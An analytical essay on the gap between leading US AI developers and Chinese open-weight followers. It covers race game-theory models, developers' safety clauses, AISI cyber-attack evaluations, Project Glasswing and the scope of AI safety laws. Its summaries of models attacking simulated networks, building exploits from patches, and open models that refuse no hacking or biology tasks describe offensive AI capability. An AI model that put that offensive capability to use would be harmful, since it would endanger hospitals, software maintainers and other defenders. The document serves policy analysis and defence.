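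OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens is one of the largest of actual use. According to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, the share of Chinese open models in the study rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, averaging 13% over the year. Closed models such as GPT-5 still had about 70%. In 2026, Gul found that Xiaomi alone had reached nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens within 12 months of launching its first models.

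RAND found, in Masoud's summary, that China's share of global AI model use jumped from about 3% to 13% after the release of R1. The largest gains were in developing countries and in countries with closer ties to China. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and that other developers have made more than 200,000 models from them.

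None of these figures is a true world market share. OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, which favours cheap models, but its data omit companies such as Airbnb that run the models themselves. Download counts can include repeat downloads by one user and models that are never used. Chinese models clearly account for a substantial minority of worldwide use, but they bring in much less money. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August, while the House report describes leading Chinese developers as sustaining heavy losses with state support.

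Revenue matters because it pays for the next model. Axios warned in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheap Chinese models could turn America's best ones into expensive niche products. If so, the follower would weaken the leader financially without overtaking it. Anthropic's revenue suggests this had not happened by August. Matching the leader on benchmarks may not be enough to win customers. Cloutier and colleagues gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Fable 5 but still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it.

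### Does a lead compound?

A lead compounds if being ahead helps a developer get further ahead. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage". A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models increasingly do the research themselves. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems largely build their own successors.

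Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its models become good enough to make research ten times as fast. Before the follower reaches the same point, the leader does research that would have taken 60 months at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and remains six months behind, but each of those months now represents ten times as much progress. A lead can therefore become far more valuable without getting longer. It is decisive only if the leader uses the temporary advantage to gain something the follower can't later undo, such as lasting military superiority.

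Diminishing returns would shrink the advantage. If every major improvement takes six months of research at the old pace, 60 months' worth of research produces ten. If the first takes six months and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the same research produces only three.

For the lead to grow in months too, the leader has to go through each stage of development faster than the follower later does. The next table compares conditions that would make the lead grow with those that would keep it constant or shrink it.

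| Factor | Lead grows | Lead stays constant or shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Models that speed up research | The leader keeps its best ones to itself | Followers soon have similar ones, or can rent the leader's |
| New methods | They stay secret | They spread through papers, staff and products |
| Main limit on research | Compute, of which the leader has more | Ideas, which followers can copy |
| Returns to more research | They stay high | They fall quickly |

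Evidence of faster research comes mostly from the leading developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models, at Anthropic and across the industry. The release dates are consistent with this. OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average in the current era of AI agents, compared with 120 days in the reasoning era and 213 before that. But more frequent releases can also mean that each model improves less on the one before.

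Followers have not so far fallen steadily further behind, as they would if the lead compounded. If anything, open-weight developers have taken less time to match the first model of each successive era. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to parity and then quickly fell behind, which could mean that each month of lag now contains more progress, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and cites an estimate that the United States would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the simple catch-up formula used above for chip controls, an elevenfold shortage without distillation produces a delay of only 7 to 13 months, depending on how fast compute and software improve. The upper end of Anthropic's range would therefore need another source, most obviously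 compounding, which is the part of its argument with the least evidence.

### A model of safety and speed

A lead could also make AI safer, because a developer with no close rival can afford to take more precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*, a game-theory model of developers competing to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each developer has a capability c, between 0 and some maximum μ, which measures how fast it could work with no precautions. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow the developer down, so its score is

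score = c − s.

The highest score wins, and a disaster gives everyone a payoff of zero.

If two developers know each other's capabilities and each wants only to win safely itself, the follower has nothing to lose, so it cuts its precautions to zero. The leader is ahead in capability by Δ and can take precautions up to that amount and still win, so its safety level is Δ and the probability of disaster is 1 − Δ. A lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 leaves 20%. Once the lead reaches 1, the winner can be completely safe.

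Less hostile rivals can be safer with the same lead. Suppose each developer thinks a rival's safe victory is half as good as its own. A leader ahead by 0.2 can now choose a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win gives the follower the same payoff (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so it gains nothing by racing harder.

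Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger increases as developers learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table applies their model to two developers that care only about winning safely themselves and whose capabilities are equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. The higher μ is, the more differences in capability matter compared with the time lost to precautions.

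| What each developer knows | Probability of disaster, μ = 1 | Probability of disaster, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Developers that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose one safety level to suit the average race. Once they know both, a leader that is only slightly ahead has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. Larger leads allow more safety, but not enough to make up for the safety lost in close races, because a developer can't be more than completely safe.

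The model has a single round and a single prize. Winning early brings no extra reward, so the leader spends its entire lead on precautions. Real companies earn more the further ahead they are, and they can change their speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, include both features. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. In the simplest case the yearly risk is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two equally capable firms that start level with safety research then both earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing if

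λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

If joint racing raises profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, the right-hand side is 5% a year. Firms may still race when the risk is somewhat above that, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to its rival. Restraint becomes the stable outcome only at a higher level of risk. The leading firm then builds a limited lead over safety research and pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the firm behind always races.

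Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for a time. The earlier result that knowledge is dangerous differs because it comes from a model of a single race, in which a developer uses information to judge how much safety it has to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh model a continuing contest, where information lets a firm notice when its rival speeds up and respond, which makes cheating less profitable. Competition between AI companies is continuous, so their model is probably the better guide to the effects of transparency.

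Theorists disagree about whether fear of disaster will restrain rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. It assumes that the winner gains a large advantage, so anyone who waits risks coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can pause and resume, and no firm wins for good. The case for expecting restraint is therefore much weaker if the first company to reach some level of AI gains a permanent advantage.

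### What developers' safety policies say about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written clauses that let them weaken their own safety requirements if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Both clauses required the rival's safeguards to be weaker, so the release of a comparable model was not enough.

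These clauses show how the two companies reasoned in 2024 and 2025, but not what either policy permits in December 2026. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as a voluntary framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the third revision in ten weeks. A company that can change its policy this easily doesn't need a special clause to relax its safeguards when a rival catches up, so the policy mainly makes it harder to relax them unnoticed.

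### Would a longer lead buy more caution?

Anthropic argues that a close race with China would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. A longer lead would relieve that pressure. Amodei believes that slowing down now would be far more useful than in 2023, because researchers can now study models capable of deception and cyberattacks. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI act as its developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. A six-month lead would cover a quarter to half of that time.

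The leader might get somewhat more time than that, since followers learn from its models. *America First* argues that slowing American developers would probably slow open-weight developers elsewhere too. Suppose a follower is 5 points behind and gains 10 points a year, of which 4 come from copying the leader. If the leader stops and the copying ends, the follower needs ten months to catch up instead of six. But the leader can use this time only once, because after a full pause it has to make the next decision to slow down without a lead.

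A more serious difficulty is that three competing companies share the lead over China. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it long before Moonshot did. In the Armstrong model, the gap between the two most capable developers determines how cautious the winner can be and still win, and both are currently American. Lengthening the lead over China would not change that gap. The three companies could use the national lead for safety only by slowing down together, which is the second step in Amodei's plan. He acknowledges that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult without government support.

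Past behaviour gives some reason to doubt that leaders will use extra time for safety. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos generation and the general release of Fable 5, a little over half as long, even though the models were much more capable. The comparison is rough because developers also use this period to prepare products, and better tools may have made safety testing faster.

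The leading company also has a commercial incentive to support a common limit on the pace of AI development, because the limit could protect its lead, though that would not make the limit unsafe. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, even if the concern is sincere.

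Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is much better evidence than a statement of principle that Anthropic is willing to give up a lead. But a company can pause releases without pausing development. A pause also keeps the newest models away from followers that might train on their outputs, so the gap between released models could shrink while the gap between internal models grows. Rivals would then find it harder to tell whether Anthropic had slowed down, which is the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

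Trying to lengthen the lead can speed up the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a racing country as one that acts mainly to reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids restrictions on its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. A country that wants a lead for the sake of safety accepts restrictions on its own developers but also tries to slow its competitors. Until that country actually slows its own companies, Beijing has little way to tell whether its chip controls are meant for safety or for winning outright. Amodei, who wants to keep the controls, concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

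The case for racing also depends on someone else racing now or soon. Chan's account of Chinese policy gives some reason to doubt this. However, a Chinese company could pursue AGI even if its government had other priorities, and American pressure might change those priorities.

A longer lead makes it easier for the leading companies to be cautious, but they still have to choose caution, and competition among American companies gives each of them a reason not to. The safety argument for extending the lead is therefore stronger when those companies also face binding limits. Without such limits, OpenAI and Google can respond to Anthropic's pause by slowing down too or by trying to win its customers.

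## The gap as time to prepare for dangerous capabilities

A lead can also help people outside the leading companies. When a model becomes good at breaking into computer networks, its developer can restrict who uses it. A follower may publish an equally capable model some months later without those restrictions. Hospitals, banks and software companies can use the months in between to strengthen their defences. This preparation time runs from a dangerous capability's first appearance until it is widely available without the first developer's safeguards.

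### From a "critical period" to adaptation buffers

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, like other capabilities, to appear first at the largest developers and spread later as costs fall. They call the time before malicious users obtain a dangerous capability the "critical period". In this period, the first developer can test for the danger and warn the government, which can fund defences or restrict materials that attackers would need. Leading developers can also use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This works only if defence is feasible in the field concerned and the leaders' models are good enough. It may also require legal permission, since an automated defence system may have to enter sensitive networks.

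*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called for more work on adapting society to advanced AI, to complement limits on what the models can do. In April 2025, policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* named the gap an "adaptation buffer" and built a strategy around it. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep the most dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner objected that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. By analogy, if a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to monitor anyone who owned a large plot of land.

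Policies aimed at the frontier avoid this problem because the largest training runs stay expensive. Chip export controls can therefore limit how many developers compete at the frontier, but they can't stop someone from running a model with last year's capabilities on eight GPUs. Toner still favours delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities, provided that governments use the delay to prepare. When Toner pressed supporters of nonproliferation, many said they wanted a delay of only a year or two, so the practical disagreement may be smaller than it sounds.

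Toner's buffer can start before any model has the capability, because it begins when people can clearly foresee it. The time that defenders have is

T = g − s,

where g is the time from the capability's first appearance to its wide availability, and s is the time from its first appearance until defenders know about it. If g is six months and the developer keeps the capability secret for two, defenders have four months. If good tests reveal three months in advance that the capability is coming, s is −3 and defenders have nine. Governments can therefore gain time either by slowing the spread or by forecasting better.

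### How far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the best measurements of g. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which were divided into four levels of difficulty. Tasks at the highest level normally require at least ten years of experience. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

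Recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap was larger on the simulated network, where DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not at the frontier in cybersecurity, so V4 Pro trailed the leading models by more than seven months on that test. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks. A model may also stall on a network because it can't sustain a long plan, rather than because it lacks security knowledge.

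In October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the cybersecurity version of its index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap seems to count back from October, whereas AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so AISI's method, which the table uses throughout, would give a gap of about four or five months.

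| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, March and April 2026 | 4 to 5 |

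These gaps are similar to those for general capability. Epoch cautions that some of its scores rest on only a few tests. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full capabilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The followers were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. A low price matters a great deal when a model succeeds occasionally and its user can keep trying, but it doesn't help with a task that the model can never do.

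### Kimi K3 on the simulated network

One such model was Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI tested in July 2026 on the same 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's earlier results for GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) quotes the result for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

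| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 2 |
| Mythos Preview, at launch | Not given | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, version tested in May | Not given | 6 |
| Best US models, July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the first Mythos Preview in three of ten, but ten attempts each are too few to tell the two models apart on this test. If K3's true success rate is 10%, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), but on a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders. The simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the end that was built in deliberately. K3's success therefore shows only that it can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has a foothold inside.

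K3 was much weaker at exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The assessors tested models on 41 recent flaws in the engine that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Because K3 had no successes in 41 tries, its true success rate was probably below about 7%.

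K3 did poorly on exploits even though it had come within about five months of the frontier in general capability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. If so, a leader that refuses to answer dangerous cybersecurity questions also withholds training data from followers, and the time to prepare for dangerous cyber capabilities could be longer than the general gap. But a follower can also train for these capabilities directly. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. In Z.ai's own tests in August, the model beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, and ranked behind only those two on exploit development.

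### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic has made the most ambitious attempt so far to use this time to prepare. When it launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, they used the model to search their code for flaws that people and weaker models had missed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, most of them suppliers of critical infrastructure.

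Firefox is the clearest success. Version 150 of the browser, released two weeks after the launch, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", because they could now hope to find nearly all the flaws in a program, whereas before they could only make attacks expensive.

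Mozilla had more than 100 developers working on the repairs, but many open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and inspect, have only a handful of volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May the company and its partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and repairing them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 of the flaws. The bottleneck was worse by October, when Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) counted more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, then examined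 Anthropic's public list of findings.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| June | 1,596 reported to open-source maintainers | 97 |
| October | Over 29,000 possible flaws found, about 6,000 checked by people | Not given |
| November | 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list | 217 |

Since September, the list had gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck concluded that the project was overwhelming maintainers with reports of little value. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe real vulnerabilities.

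The figure of 217 understates what Glasswing achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public list covers only flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, and omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Firefox 150 alone contained more Mythos fixes than the entire list. Dividing 217 by 37,966 is also misleading, because maintainers could not fix flaws that nobody had yet checked and reported to them. In June, when the number of reports was known, maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws.

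Accurate reports can overwhelm a small project just as easily as poor ones. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), the developer pancake describes how radare2, a program for analysing software, received 372 reports at one in the morning from Anthropic's free scanning service. The reports included evidence and steps for reproducing each flaw, and pancake found no false alarms among them. But one person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and its rules call for repairing and disclosing known flaws within 24 hours.

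In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the restricted release "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results only partly support that view. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step network, which tests more than finding flaws, but GPT-5.5 nearly matched it within a month. Schneier also complained about secrecy, and that complaint is harder to answer. Anthropic and its partners have good reason to hide unrepaired flaws from attackers, but this means outsiders must take most of the claimed benefit on trust.

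### Why repairs can arrive too late

A repair protects nobody until users install it. Suppose maintainers take one month to verify a flaw, two months to repair it and another to release the new version. A hospital that updates its systems every three months may then take three more months to install it. The total is seven months, the top of AISI's range, even if a model found the flaw on the first day. These durations are illustrative, but Mozilla's usual practice suggests that long delays are common enough to matter. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Browsers are among the easier programs to update, since most can update automatically.

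A software fix can help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. Few people used to have the skill to exploit that information quickly. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and urged organisations to install fixes faster. An open-weight model could do something similar by October. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

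Once such models are freely available, defenders have only days or weeks to install each new fix before attackers can make use of it. To prepare, organisations therefore have to clear their existing backlog of flaws and also either become permanently faster at installing updates or limit the damage from flaws they haven't yet repaired. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open releases as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

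A run of critical flaws in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", gave defenders an early test of this. It included flaws in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting software GitLab. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, noted reports that security responders were under strain but took the extra people and money going into repairs as a sign that the system was working. By November, VulnCheck had found evidence of real attacks on only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. That is encouraging, although victims don't discover every attack.

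### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

An open-weight model has probably matched Mythos Preview at attacking networks, but nobody has shown that one has matched it at exploit development. In June 2026, AISI official Andrew Strait estimated that open models were five to seven months behind and expected them to match Mythos within months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Mythos Preview appeared in April, so that lag implied a match between September and November. In October, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index was still GLM-5.3, which scored 160, 5 points below Mythos Preview.

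On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Claude Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview, and AISI treats it as the closed frontier of June 2026. K3.1 Pro's comparable performance therefore suggests that it has also reached the level of Mythos Preview, though AISI's comparison does not include the older model.

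*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a small network with standard protections, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did, although their average progress was similar. Neither model could break into the third network, which had no known weakness, in 12 attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into it in every completed run. With so few attempts, the tests could have missed modest differences between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, and AISI did not test exploit development, where K3 had been furthest behind.

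K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI had no safeguards to remove. Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs on the first network cost the same, each success there cost about $140 on average, including the failed runs.

The release dates give a rough estimate of how long defenders had. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, and K3.1 Pro's weights appeared in November, so g was between eight and nine months. Defenders outside Anthropic learned of the model six weeks after its staff did, which left them about seven months. Organisations that joined Glasswing later had less time with the model, and most organisations never had access to it.

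### Late warnings and shorter gaps

The argument assumes that somebody notices a dangerous capability when it first appears. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer may miss one, which people may then discover only after the model is in wide use. Testers could have underestimated even Mythos Preview. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that some benchmarks understated its improvement because earlier models already scored near the maximum. AISI's 32-step network showed more of the improvement because no earlier model had finished it. Testers therefore need tasks that today's models fail, and need to replace those tasks as models improve.

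A developer can also discover a capability and not disclose it. Anthropic had commercial and reputational reasons to announce Mythos Preview, but another company might prefer to keep its best model for its own use. Followers could then reach the same capability before defenders knew it existed. Toner raises the possibility that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have almost no time to prepare, because nobody can recall the weights.

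The preparation time can also shrink, as it did in cybersecurity between 2025 and July 2026. The lag of about four and a half months between Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro suggests that the gap has since held roughly steady. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and defenders had no more time than before to prepare for them. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

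Followers can add some preparation time themselves. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but hardly long enough for a large organisation to change how it installs updates.

A slowdown by the leading developers would both hurt and help defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that it lets others catch up, so defenders using the best models would lose some of their advantage over attackers using older ones. But followers would not reach existing capabilities any sooner. New capabilities would also arrive more slowly, so defenders might finish repairing the flaws found with the last generation of models.

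### Biological threats

The argument is weakest in biology, where a longer warning may not produce a defence. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and manufacture, and people then have to agree to take it. Having a better model doesn't necessarily give the defender the advantage either. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that is very good at predicting protein structures but still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

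Biological capabilities may also appear first at a small developer. Training an early version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, took about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Many universities and companies could train a specialised model with that much compute, and regulators who watched only the largest developers would get no warning.

For general-purpose models, Toner thought the buffer had already begun by April 2025. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and followers were then only months behind. The Next Web reports that by mid-2026 GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind closed models on both biology and cyber tasks, and refused none of them. Some of the defences Toner suggests, such as a universal flu vaccine, would take far longer than a few months.

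Other measures are quicker because they don't depend on finding a cure. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening limits what an attacker can obtain no matter which model gave the advice, so it remains useful after the capability has spread. But it has to cover nearly all suppliers, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen its orders.

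## Which developers safety laws reach

A safety law can require only the developers it covers to report dangerous capabilities or guard their models against misuse. Legislators can base coverage on the compute used in training, the capabilities a model shows in tests, the company's size or spending, or how widely people use the model, but each of these criteria leaves out some fast followers.

### Four ways to decide whom to cover

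| Basis | Followers it catches | Followers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Those that spend nearly as much on training as the leaders | Efficient ones, such as DeepSeek in 2024 |
| Tested capability | Any that reach the chosen level, however they trained | Those that release a model before anyone tests it |
| Company size or spending | Large groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan | Start-ups, and developers that give their models away |
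| Deployment or users | Those with popular products, such as ByteDance's Doubao | Those with new or little-used models |

Western safety laws usually cover developers based on how much compute they use for training, mainly because a developer can calculate this before training starts. This test misses developers that need much less compute than the leaders did, including many fast followers.

Tested capability is the closest measure of a model's danger, but the result depends on the test. Kimi K3, for example, was much weaker at exploiting software flaws than its general scores suggested. A law would therefore need a separate test for each danger. Testers also need the finished model, so a bad result comes too late if the developer has already published the weights.

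Revenue is a poor measure of open-weight developers' influence, since companies such as Airbnb use open-weight models without paying the developers. Spending would be a better measure, because even a developer that gives its models away has to pay for chips and staff. But American or European regulators would struggle to check the accounts of a private company in Beijing.

Counting users suits harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. It would not cover a little-known model used by one group of hackers, and nobody can count the private copies of an open-weight model. China already has a test based on deployment. In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears describes rules from 2023 that cover generative AI services for the Chinese public, but not research or internal tools. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs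 a government security assessment before it opens, and 346 services had filed with the regulator by April 2025. These rules reach nearly every Chinese follower with a public chatbot, whatever its size. However, the assessments cover content rather than dangerous capabilities, and the rules apply to the service rather than the model.

### The tests in Europe, California and New York

The European Union treats compute as evidence of capability. Under the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission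 within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot get an exemption on the basis of its safeguards.

A model below the threshold can still come under the stricter rules if it matches the most advanced models in tests or if the Commission designates it using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces these criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, training data, compute and users. A model is presumed to have a large impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

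In the EU, developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after it gained these powers, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

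California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2026 would take on these additional duties in January 2027.

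California's legislature deliberately left followers out. In its findings, it mentioned "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also accepted that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

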